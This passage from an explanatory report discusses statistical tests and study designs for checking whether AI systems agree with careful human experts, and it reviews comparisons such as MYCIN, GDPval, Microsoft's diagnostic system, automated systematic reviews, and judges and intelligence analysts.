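| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, AI | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random answers | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The AI passed the test for films but failed it for political statements. He and colleagues conclude that models can replace people more easily in rating films than in checking facts, which takes knowledge and evidence. They also found that the model tended to choose ratings near the middle of the truthfulness scale.

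The PolitiFact result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Alpha hardly changed when the AI replaced a person, and if anything it rose slightly. The AI failed because the estimates were too uncertain to establish equivalence, not because it was shown to judge differently from people. Random answers came closer to passing than the AI did. They lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin, because replacing one person out of 43 has little effect on a group's agreement. He et al. show that this effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. The margin was also very unstable, varying by 0.030 around its average of 0.034.

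The p-values also depend on how many times the tester resamples the judgments, because each resample adds an alpha score and the formula treats the number of scores as its sample size. On MovieLens, p tended to fall as the number of resamples rose, even with no new ratings. The MovieLens result is still more convincing than the other, because random answers clearly lowered agreement there and the AI's answers did not.

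### AltRA-Test

Both of these procedures require the same people to judge many items, which is a serious obstacle when judgments are slow. Calderon and colleagues recommend that each analyst answer at least 30 questions. If one judgment takes five hours, as Ought estimated, that is 150 hours per analyst. The test in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) requires at least three human answers to each question, but different people can answer different questions. A hundred questions would still take 1,500 hours, but up to 300 analysts could share the work.

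The test works by resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of questions with replacement.
2. For each one, draw k human answers at random, usually three.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of those answers, chosen at random, with the AI's.
4. Calculate agreement for the human panels, R_h, and for the mixed panels, R_m. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha.
5. Add the margin to the difference R_m − R_h.
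6. Repeat the process several hundred times. The AI passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

The constant c is normally 0.1, which lets the AI increase disagreement by at most 10 percent. If human agreement is 0.9, the margin is 0.01, and if it is 0.4, the margin is 0.06. The term k_c / k adjusts for panel size, where k_c is the size for which the tester set c. One substitution matters less in a larger panel, so the term makes the margin smaller, which addresses the problem that arose with the 43 crowd workers.

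Omar and colleagues chose c using simulations in which they knew the correct answers. With 200 questions, an AI that was more accurate than the simulated people passed 98 percent of the time, and a less accurate one passed about 1 percent of the time. They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. The models passed in 71 of these pairs, or 35 percent. When each model used its best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95, or 47 percent.

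Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at judging the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was. One dataset, of labelled photographs, also had correct answers, which the researchers used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

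The choice of test can still change the result. On the datasets where both could run, AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On irony detection, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the other test. On judging whether chatbot conversations were safe, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the other. Without correct answers, nobody can say which test was right, so a tester should choose both the test and the margin in advance.

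### Should an AI fail for agreeing too well?

The rule-following system from the previous section agrees with each noisy analyst 90 percent of the time, while two such analysts agree with each other 82 percent of the time. With a 5-point margin and enough questions, the system passes a non-inferiority test but fails an equivalence test.

This happens with real data too. On the chatbot conversations, replacing one person with the model Gemma-3-12B raised the panel's agreement from 0.20 to 0.22. The model failed the Statistical Turing Test (p = 0.08) but passed a version that used only the lower of the two tests (p below 0.01). Omar and colleagues also built an equivalence version of AltRA-Test. In their simulations, changing only the decision rule cut the pass rate of the more accurate AIs from 98.4 percent to 3 percent.

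He and colleagues want an AI that blends into a group of people, so in their view an unusually consistent AI should fail because it stands out. Omar and colleagues want to know whether an AI can replace an annotator, and they argue that one that does better than the annotator should pass, and that a cheap one can be worth using even if it is slightly worse.

Non-inferiority in agreement is usually the better standard for the claim that an AI reaches the conclusions careful analysts would have reached, because it would make little sense to fail an AI for lacking analysts' random errors. Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI does best on their measure of agreement by always giving the majority answer.

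An equivalence test is more suitable when the variation among analysts matters. Suppose a minister runs an AI many times to find out how divided analysts would be over whether a ceasefire will hold. If 70 percent of analysts would say yes but the AI answers yes on every run, it matches the majority but hides the disagreement the minister wanted to see. The equivalence version of AltRA-Test would catch some of these cases, but it needs much more data. In simulations where the AI was exactly as accurate as the people, the AI passed only 36 percent of the time with 200 questions and 52 percent with 300, using a slightly wider margin.

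Testers should also report which kind of test they used. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) calls a model "statistically indistinguishable" from people after it passed the Alternative Annotator Test, but that is a non-inferiority test, which cannot show equivalence. The wording did little harm in this case, because the model and all three people gave identical answers to the 29 items.

None of these results shows that an AI is as accurate as analysts. To test that, Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing the other people's answers with the correct ones and setting the margin to zero. Counting how many people the AI beats can then correct a misleading average. If an AI scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the AI beats their average of 60 but only one of the three. When a single expert sets the standard, Calderon and colleagues compare the AI's and other people's answers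 with the expert's. A tester could instead use a panel's conclusion after discussion as the standard, to see whether the AI comes closer to it than analysts working alone do.

### What these tests can miss

All three procedures measure agreement with people, so they are useful only if people agree with one another to some extent. When Omar and colleagues simulated people whose agreement was below 0.05, an AI that answered at random passed AltRA-Test in 62 to 92 percent of runs. The random AI never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets had lower agreement, but the totals of 71 and 95 include them. The PolitiFact workers in He and colleagues' experiment, with an alpha of 0.098, were also below this threshold, so a pass there would not mean much.

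The tests also cannot detect errors that the AI and the analysts share, since a shared error counts as agreement. With public datasets such as the red-card data, some of the agreement may come from what the AI memorized in training.

An AI can pass while disagreeing with a minority. The people who rated the chatbot conversations belonged to 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed AltRA-Test against everyone together, but only one also passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one also failed in two more groups. They failed narrowly, and with 13 tests per model some failures may have been due to chance. Among analysts, the minority may be the specialists who know the subject best. In simulations with a large and a small group with different views, an AI that matched the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated,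 even if it made fewer random errors than the people. An AI that identified the shared address in the shipping-company case would have the same problem if the tester compared it with the answers the analysts gave before their meeting.

Finally, these tests are for labels and ratings, whereas an intelligence report is prose. Calderon and colleagues tried one dataset of free text, in which people wrote short descriptions of abstract puzzle shapes. They used four language-processing models to measure how similar the descriptions were. Google's Gemini Flash beat 66 and 62 percent of the people when similarity was measured with two of these models, enough to pass, but only 42 and 32 percent with the other two. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether reports agree, since "the government will survive the year" and "the government will not survive the year" differ by one word but contradict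 each other.

A tester could instead write a list of questions in advance and have the AI and the analysts answer each one separately from their reports. That would make the conclusions comparable but leave out the reasoning, the caveats and any issue that only one side thought to raise. The questions would also have to come from many reports. Twenty judgments about one country's army may all depend on the same assumption about its leader, and so count for much less than twenty independent cases. A single report such as the CIA's therefore could not establish equivalence under any of these procedures, even if every analyst agreed with it.

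## How should the human side of the comparison be set up?

All of these tests take the human answers as given, so passing means little if the human baseline is poor. If the analysts were novices, or had ten minutes for a question that needed two days, an AI could match them and still reach different conclusions from careful analysts.

*Position*, by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), makes this criticism of AI research in general. It draws on measurement theory, which studies whether a test measures what its designers intend, to build a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then reviews 115 baselines against a checklist based on that framework. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although researchers often call models "super-human". *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by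 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. It cites *Position* for several faults: samples are often too small, reports claim that a model beats the "human average" without defining which humans, and testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money.

### Which analysts, and how many?

The analysts should come from the group the claim is about, and the tester should check that they do. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of AI on protein design, required its experts to have a PhD or at least five years' equivalent experience and checked this against their résumés and publications. Even so, only seven of the 11 had the preferred hands-on experience with the software.

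One analyst per question is too few. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had one researcher and three AI models each write a one-page plan for each of eight projects. The AI plans compared best where the human plan was weak, and the weakest human plan scored 2.4 out of 5. Because only one person wrote that plan, we can't tell whether the project was hard to plan or the author made little effort. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim, based on one person's answers, that an image classifier had beaten human performance.

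Using the best of several analysts as the baseline sets a high standard, but that standard rises with the number of analysts, so a claim about typical analysts needs everyone's answers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, at least two per task, and took the best attempt on each task as the baseline. If each analyst independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a crucial fact, the best of two will have it 51 percent of the time, the best of three 66 percent and the best of ten 97 percent.

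Once each question has a few analysts, adding questions usually helps more than adding analysts. Jaffe and Sherburn's results often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so most of their uncertainty came from which tasks they happened to include.

### Time, pay and sources

Analysts need the same sources as the AI but more time. If the AI can search the web while the analysts have only a folder of documents, they may disagree only because the AI read something the analysts hadn't. But analysts held to the few minutes an AI takes would give quick judgments, and the test is meant to compare the AI with careful ones. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same computing budget and up to 120 hours, and also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. Resources can be equal by one measure and unequal by another. In this case the computing budgets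 matched, but an expert attempt cost $9,123 on average and one by the best model cost $282.

People and machines should also get matching instructions, because differences in how they receive a task can hide what either can do, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out. *ABLE* changed only the formatting of its instructions, to make them easier for people to read. It also asked participants after each task how much time pressure they had felt, which helps a tester check whether they had enough time for the slow judgments.

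Paying analysts per question encourages them to rush, and an hourly rate gives them no extra reason to be careful. A bonus for correct answers works only if there is ground truth and the analysts can't look it up. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI, recommends designing incentives deliberately and documenting them, since they can change how participants behave.

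Whether analysts should work alone or in teams depends on the claim being tested. Three analysts who work together produce one conclusion, so the tester can't measure how often they would have agreed independently. But if colleagues normally challenge every draft, analysts working alone may miss things that review would have caught, which would give the AI an easier standard to meet. The tester can get both baselines by having the analysts record their own conclusions first and then meet to agree on a joint one.

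### Keeping AI out of the human answers

If analysts consult an AI, the test partly compares the AI with itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected answers from 424 online participants and disabled copying and pasting, but let them use AI tools to search for information. Participants averaged about three minutes per item. This baseline may suit other purposes, but its judgments are neither independent of AI nor slow.

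*ABLE* banned AI assistants and had participants install browser extensions that block AI-generated search results. But participants worked remotely, and an extension can't stop someone from using a phone. Supervised rooms and computers without AI access are safer. Jaffe and Sherburn used a narrower ban. Their experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same AI programmer carried out the experiments for both experts and models. This kept differences in programming skill out of the comparison while leaving the experts' judgments to the experts. Either kind of ban may hurt the performance of analysts who are used to working with AI.

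### What to record, and what to fix in advance

Each analyst should record a conclusion, a probability and the main reasons before seeing any AI output. Without probabilities, an analyst at 55 percent and an AI at 45 percent count as disagreeing, while an analyst at 55 and an AI at 95 count as agreeing. The reasons are needed to work out why two conclusions differed and to notice when identical conclusions rested on incompatible evidence. Analysts should also note how long they worked, which sources they used and whether they already knew the outcome.

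The tester should preregister the study by committing to a plan before collecting data. The plan should name the questions, the analysts, the AI model and its prompt, the main measure, the statistical test, the margin and the rules for excluding answers. If a tester tries five unrelated measures, and an AI that should fail has a 5 percent chance of passing on each, it has a 23 percent chance of passing on at least one.

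Ten governments' AI testing bodies, including those of the US, the UK and Japan, published guidance in July 2026 that describes preregistration as best practice. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, covers only automatically graded tests, not expert assessments, so it contains little on running a human baseline. It does recommend that human baselines be statistically robust and that testers use power analysis to calculate how many questions they need to detect a given difference. It also recommends adjusting prompts on questions that are not in the final test. Otherwise, a tester could keep changing the prompt until the AI happened to agree with the analysts.

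### Blinding the graders

A report's style can reveal who wrote it even after names are removed. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave graders unlabelled documents in *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of AI and professional work in 44 occupations, but acknowledge that style may still have identified the models' work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the text unchanged because they wanted to judge the work as delivered.

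Liu and colleagues did more to make the AI and human plans look alike. All the plans had the same visual format and followed one template, with no more than five steps and a methods section of under 300 words. ChatGPT was used to correct the grammar of the human plans. Four human reviewers still correctly identified 79 percent of the AI plans and 72 percent of the human ones. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or had a timetable in round numbers. They took specific citations, informal jargon and the word "we" as signs of a human author.

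Blinding works better on some kinds of text than others. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which spine surgeons couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from human ones, and another in which university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human texts. A tester has to check each time whether graders can guess the author. The tester should report the results for AI and human texts separately, because a grader who always answers "AI" identifies every AI text.

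The check also needs enough texts. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), clinicians compared AI-written medical case reports with published ones. They said which report in each pair they thought an AI had written and, separately, which they preferred, so the study could distinguish recognising an AI report from disliking it. But there were only five pairs, and a clinician guessing at random would get at least four right 19 percent of the time.

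A tester could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Give the AI and the analysts the same template and word limit.
2. Have someone outside the study copy each report's conclusions and probabilities into a plain list, and have a second person check that the meaning hasn't changed.
3. Ask graders to write down their own answer to the question, or the points a good answer must contain, before they see any report.
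4. Have them score the lists of conclusions.
5. Show them the full reports in random order, and have them score the reasoning and the writing separately.
6. Ask them at the end who wrote each report, how sure they are and why.

Step 3 keeps graders from using the AI's answer as the standard for judging it. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution when they checked an automated grader in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Three annotators each wrote their own scoring rubric and graded the answers before seeing the automated rubric or scores.

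Scoring conclusions separately from prose keeps a well-written report from getting credit for a wrong answer. Graders can do this with practice. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders scored factual accuracy separately from overall quality after studying two example essays with suggested scores. But they were also told that they were more likely to win a bonus if their scores resembled other graders' scores. That rewards predicting other graders' scores and can make agreement look higher than it is.

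Asking graders last whether a human or an AI wrote a report keeps their guess from influencing their scores. Liu and colleagues' human reviewers guessed first. They also saw the whole set of plans, and one guessed "AI" partly because they had "already selected two humans". Showing each grader only one report per question would prevent guessing by elimination, but it would require more graders.

If graders recognise the AI's reports, the scores may still be sound. The tester can compare the scores of reports whose author the graders guessed correctly with the scores of the rest, but a difference wouldn't prove prejudice, because a grader may mark a report down for a real fault and also guess from that fault that an AI wrote it. Some of the cues that Liu and colleagues' reviewers used were real faults, such as unrealistic timetables and irrelevant methods.

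### Checking AI graders against people

Expert grading is slow. Each comparison in GDPval took more than an hour, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI grader. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. Although the two rates look close, they don't show whether the AI grader's errors cancel out or all favour the same side.

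In Liu and colleagues' study, AI graders favoured the AI-written plans, while human reviewers gave AI and human plans almost the same average score, about 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The gap remained when the AI graders scored the plans before judging who wrote them. For Claude, the gap was about 1.1 points on clarity and structure but only 0.6 on whether the methods suited the goal, which suggests that much of it came from presentation. The AI graders could have been right, since the human reviewers often disagreed and nobody knows the plans' true quality. But a tester who used only one kind of grader would have reached a different conclusion depending on whether the graders were people or AI.

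Adding more AI graders wouldn't have solved this, because all four that Liu and colleagues tried preferred the AI plans. The tester needs human scores for a representative sample of both AI and human reports, as the International Network also recommends for automated grading in general. The sample must be large enough to be informative. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an AI grader that compared AI work with experts' work agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 percent. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent.

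### Forty questions and 240 analyst-days

Suppose an agency picks forty yes-or-no questions from its archive, such as whether a government would devalue its currency within six months. Three analysts work on each question separately, for two days each, which takes 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 analyst-days. At eight hours a day and $119 an hour, the rate in Jaffe and Sherburn's cost estimate, that is about $228,000. If three graders also compared each analyst's report with the AI's, each spending an hour per pair, grading would take another 45 person-days.

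If three analysts each answered every question, each would need 80 working days. Twelve analysts could instead answer ten questions each in 20 days. Ten questions per person is too few for the Alternative Annotator Test, but AltRA-Test allows it.

Because these are past questions, everyone must work from documents that existed before the outcome. The analysts should not have worked on the cases at the time, and the outcomes should be more recent than the AI's training data. The agency should adjust its prompts on other archive questions that need no new human answers. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 percent of a test's items for adjustment, but doing so here would leave only 8 to 12 of the forty questions for the final comparison.

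Now suppose that any two analysts agree on 80 percent of the questions and that the AI behaves exactly like a fourth analyst. A typical result would be:

| Analysts | AI sides with | Questions | AI–analyst agreement | Analyst–analyst agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | all three | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 0 | none | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 to 1 | the majority | 9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
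| 2 to 1 | the minority | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Both kinds of agreement average 80 percent, so the mean difference is zero. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the standard error is 0.32 / √40, or about 5 points. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +8 points. The AI would therefore pass with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5, even though it agrees with the analysts as often, on average, as they agree with one another.

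An actual study could easily turn out worse than this typical one. With a 10-point margin, such an AI would pass a non-inferiority test only about 63 percent of the time and an equivalence test about 26 percent of the time. The agency would need about 64 questions, or 384 analyst-days, to give the AI an 80 percent chance of passing the non-inferiority test. With a 5-point margin, the agency would need about 250 questions and 1,500 analyst-days.

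The forty questions could be enough to detect an AI that is much worse than the analysts. A standard significance test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of a little over 20 points, such as agreement with analysts on 58 percent of questions instead of 80. The estimate of the AI's accuracy would still be imprecise. If it got 32 questions right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. The study would also provide little evidence about rare, serious errors, because even if the AI made none in forty questions, its true rate of such errors could be as high as 7 percent.

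With the same 240 analyst-days, the agency could assign two analysts to each of sixty questions. It would measure agreement about as precisely and accuracy somewhat better, but it could no longer use AltRA-Test, which requires three human answers per question.

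## What have blind comparisons of AI and experts found?

AI systems have done well in comparisons with experts and have outperformed them in several. But the researchers usually recorded which work graders preferred, how often each side was right, or how much an AI tool helped people. Few checked whether the AI and the experts reached the same conclusions.

### MYCIN's prescriptions

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues tested it on ten cases of meningitis. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student.

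Eight outside experts on meningitis first wrote down how they would treat each patient themselves. They then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, which gave each prescriber 80 ratings:

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Specialist in training | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
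| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The test still needed the human prescriptions for comparison. Without them, MYCIN's 65 percent rating would have looked like a failure, but the experts rejected more than a third of the best specialist's advice too.

The trial measured acceptability, which is a weaker standard than agreement. Raters could call a prescription equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable, and the 65 percent combines the first two. MYCIN could therefore have earned that score without ever choosing the drugs a rater would have chosen. This may not matter much in medicine, where several treatments often work, but it matters more when the question has only one right answer, such as whether a factory makes weapons.

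### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval uses a similar design for office work. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals, who averaged 14 years of experience, turn pieces of their own work into tasks. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours, and the longest take weeks. Graders from the same occupation then compared the professional's work with the AI's. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

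In the 2025 results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives these figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
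| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Stronger models have come out since, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes. The April announcement doesn't specify whether human experts or an automated grader scored the work. Patwardhan and colleagues recommended using human experts and did not consider their automated grader a full substitute.

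Counting ties in the AI's favor inflates its score. If an AI and the professionals were equally good, and graders called 20 percent of comparisons a tie, each side would win 40 percent and the AI would score 60 percent. An equally good AI would therefore score above 50 percent whenever there were ties, so Claude Opus 4.1 was further behind the professionals than its score of 47.6 percent makes it appear. GPT-5.5's lead is too large to explain this way, because an equally good AI would match its score only if about 70 percent of the comparisons were ties.

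The tasks are also easier to start than much real analysis because each prompt contains the full context. An analyst often has to work out what the client needs to know and which documents are relevant. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it performed worse.

### Why a preferred report may reach a different conclusion

Graders' ratings don't measure how often an AI and human analysts reach the same conclusion. Suppose analysts and an AI each write a memo advising a bank on whether to make each of 100 loans, and graders rate the AI's memo at least as good in 85 cases. The AI would score 85 percent whether it gave the same advice as the analysts 95 times or only 20 times, because graders can prefer the better argued of two memos that give opposite advice, or call a tie if both are argued well.

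The AI may win some comparisons because it disagrees with the analyst. If it finds a debt that the analyst missed, it will advise against a loan that the analyst supported, and graders will rightly prefer its memo. An AI that did this more often would win more comparisons while agreeing with analysts less.

An AI can also lose a blind comparison when it agrees with the expert. For example, a memo with the right advice could lose to one with the same advice because its layout is broken. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files.

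In GDPval, appearance affected the overall rankings as well as individual comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues intended graders to consider style and format along with correctness, as a client would. GPT-5 did best on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, and Claude came first overall. Graders spent only about an hour on each comparison. They could check a calculation but could seldom redo seven hours of analysis, so they would probably miss an error that takes a day to find.

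With two additions, GDPval could measure how often AI and professionals agree. Graders could record whether the two pieces of work reach the same conclusion, though some tasks, such as designing a slide deck, have no conclusion to compare. A second professional could also complete each task, to show how often two professionals agree.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

When the right answer is known, researchers can count correct answers instead of asking graders which they prefer. Microsoft did this in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, request tests, and challenge one another's reasoning before the system settles on an answer. It also weighs each test's cost against what it might reveal.

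Physicians and the AI worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. The hardest were 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports most of these results, and the figure for physicians without reference material comes from 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on a Korean news site:

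| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without reference material | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The size of the AI's lead depends on what the physicians could look up. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as physicians, while 박 reported up to 3.7 times. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is more relevant here because a careful physician would look things up.

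Even the smaller figure comes from comparing the AI with a weak human baseline. The physicians were generalists, and as 박 notes, citing the technology site TechCrunch, a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The study therefore shows that the AI is much more accurate than generalists on cases they would normally refer. How it compares with specialists is unknown. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

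These results count against an equivalence claim. Suppose the AI and a physician each diagnose the same 100 journal cases and get 83 and 36 right. Even if the AI is right every time the physician is, they must disagree on the 47 cases that only the AI gets right. They can agree on at most the other 53, and only if they make the same mistake in all 17 cases that the AI gets wrong. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives agreement of at most 67 percent.

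As with the Politifact volunteers, the AI's greater accuracy means it could not have agreed closely with the doctors. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system would welcome that disagreement. But someone who trusts an AI's report because "a doctor would have said the same" would be wrong about what the doctor would have said in at least 47 of the 100 journal cases, even though the AI's diagnosis in those cases was right.

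### Evidence reviews

A systematic review resembles the analyst's report more closely. Reviewers search for every study on a question, decide which ones qualify, extract the results and combine them into a conclusion. This can take a year or more, so reviews are a good source of slow judgments.

The UK government's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review* (2025) compared two reviews of the same question, one done with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted review took 23 percent less time, with the largest savings in analysis and synthesis. The study measured how much AI helped a person write a review, so it doesn't show what the AI would have concluded alone. Because there was only one review of each kind, the difference in time could also be due to the people who did the work.

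*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) came closer to testing equivalence. It evaluated otto-SR, a system that selects studies and extracts data with little human involvement. For study selection, the standard was the set of slow, careful decisions that people had made in the original reviews. The system kept 96.7 percent of the studies included in those reviews, while human reviewers working in the usual way kept 81.7 percent. Both were about equally good at rejecting the rest. These figures therefore measure agreement with careful human judgment, and they include the human benchmark that GDPval lacks.

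An AI system and human experts may choose the same studies but draw different conclusions from them. Cao and colleagues also used the system to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of medical treatments. The system wrongly excluded very few studies and typically found two eligible ones per review that the original reviewers seemed to have missed. An effect became statistically significant in two of the reviews and stopped being significant in one.

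The statistical conclusion changed in three of the 12 reviews, which is a large share for a system that agreed so well on the individual steps. With only 12 reviews, though, the true rate could be from about 5 to 57 percent. The changes aren't necessarily errors. A review that includes two more relevant studies may be better than the original, and a result close to the threshold for significance can cross it after a small change in the data. Even so, the difference between finding that a treatment works and finding no clear evidence that it works matters to patients and health services.

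### Judges deciding the same case

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had 55 minutes to rule. The earlier researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

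Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

Overall rates can hide a difference like this. In an invented example, suppose judges and an AI upheld convictions at these rates:

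| Version of the case | Judges | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent supports conviction | 80% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent opposes it | 80% | 40% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent supports it | 40% | 80% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent opposes it | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

A tester who looked only at the averages would find a perfect match. A tester can find out whether the AI and the experts respond to the same things by changing one feature of a case at a time, as Posner and Saran did. Testers could vary analysts' questions in the same way, for example by changing a source's nationality but not the evidence it provides.

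GPT-4o didn't decide as experienced judges do, but it is harder to say whether that is a fault. Many lawyers would say that precedent should matter and sympathy should not, and by that standard the model decided better than the judges. Someone who thinks judges are right to temper the law with mercy would disagree. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

### Intelligence analysis

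Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues studied whether an AI tool helps people analyze intelligence (*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, 2025). They randomly assigned 30 German soldiers from a master's program in intelligence to work with or without the tool. After they excluded one person for technical reasons, 14 had the AI and 15 did not.

The soldiers had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles, only about a third of which were directly useful. The tool answered questions in ordinary language, summarized articles, and highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

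In the first part, participants answered questions such as who controlled the region at the time. In the second, they rated how likely statements were on NATO's five-point scale, which runs from "highly unlikely" (below 10 percent) to "highly likely" (above 90 percent). One statement was that Syria would admit some responsibility under international pressure.

Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues treated their answers as correct. In both parts of the task, the group with AI came closer to the experts overall. Its average score was higher than the other group's on 20 of the 21 questions in the first part.

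The advantage was clear on questions with short factual answers. On questions that required an argument, the researchers found no significant difference and concluded that AI helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. They may be right, but with groups of 14 and 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The tool also failed on both trick questions. When asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the attack, it gave an answer even though no other nation had taken part.

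The comparison doesn't support Nitzl and colleagues' further suggestion that AI can save time. They base it on the soldiers with AI taking 30 minutes and the experts nearly four hours, but the researchers stopped all the soldiers, with or without AI, at 30 minutes.

This study has a better human standard than most of the others because the experts had as much time as they wanted and saw no AI output. But the researchers compared the experts' answers with those of soldiers using AI, not with an AI's own. They also didn't report how closely each expert agreed with the other six, which would have shown how closely a soldier could reasonably be expected to agree with them. The experts nearly all agreed on at least one statement, rating it highly unlikely that the gas was anything other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. The soldiers with AI mostly shared this view, while those without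 AI rated the statement "unlikely" on average.

Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, argue that AI models appear on track to automate strategic analysis. They imagine a country with "CIA analysts in a data-center" that combine satellite images, phone locations and social media posts. Their preliminary experiment is an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with AI than without it. Even a large uplift would be weak evidence for automation, because people may be correcting the AI's mistakes.

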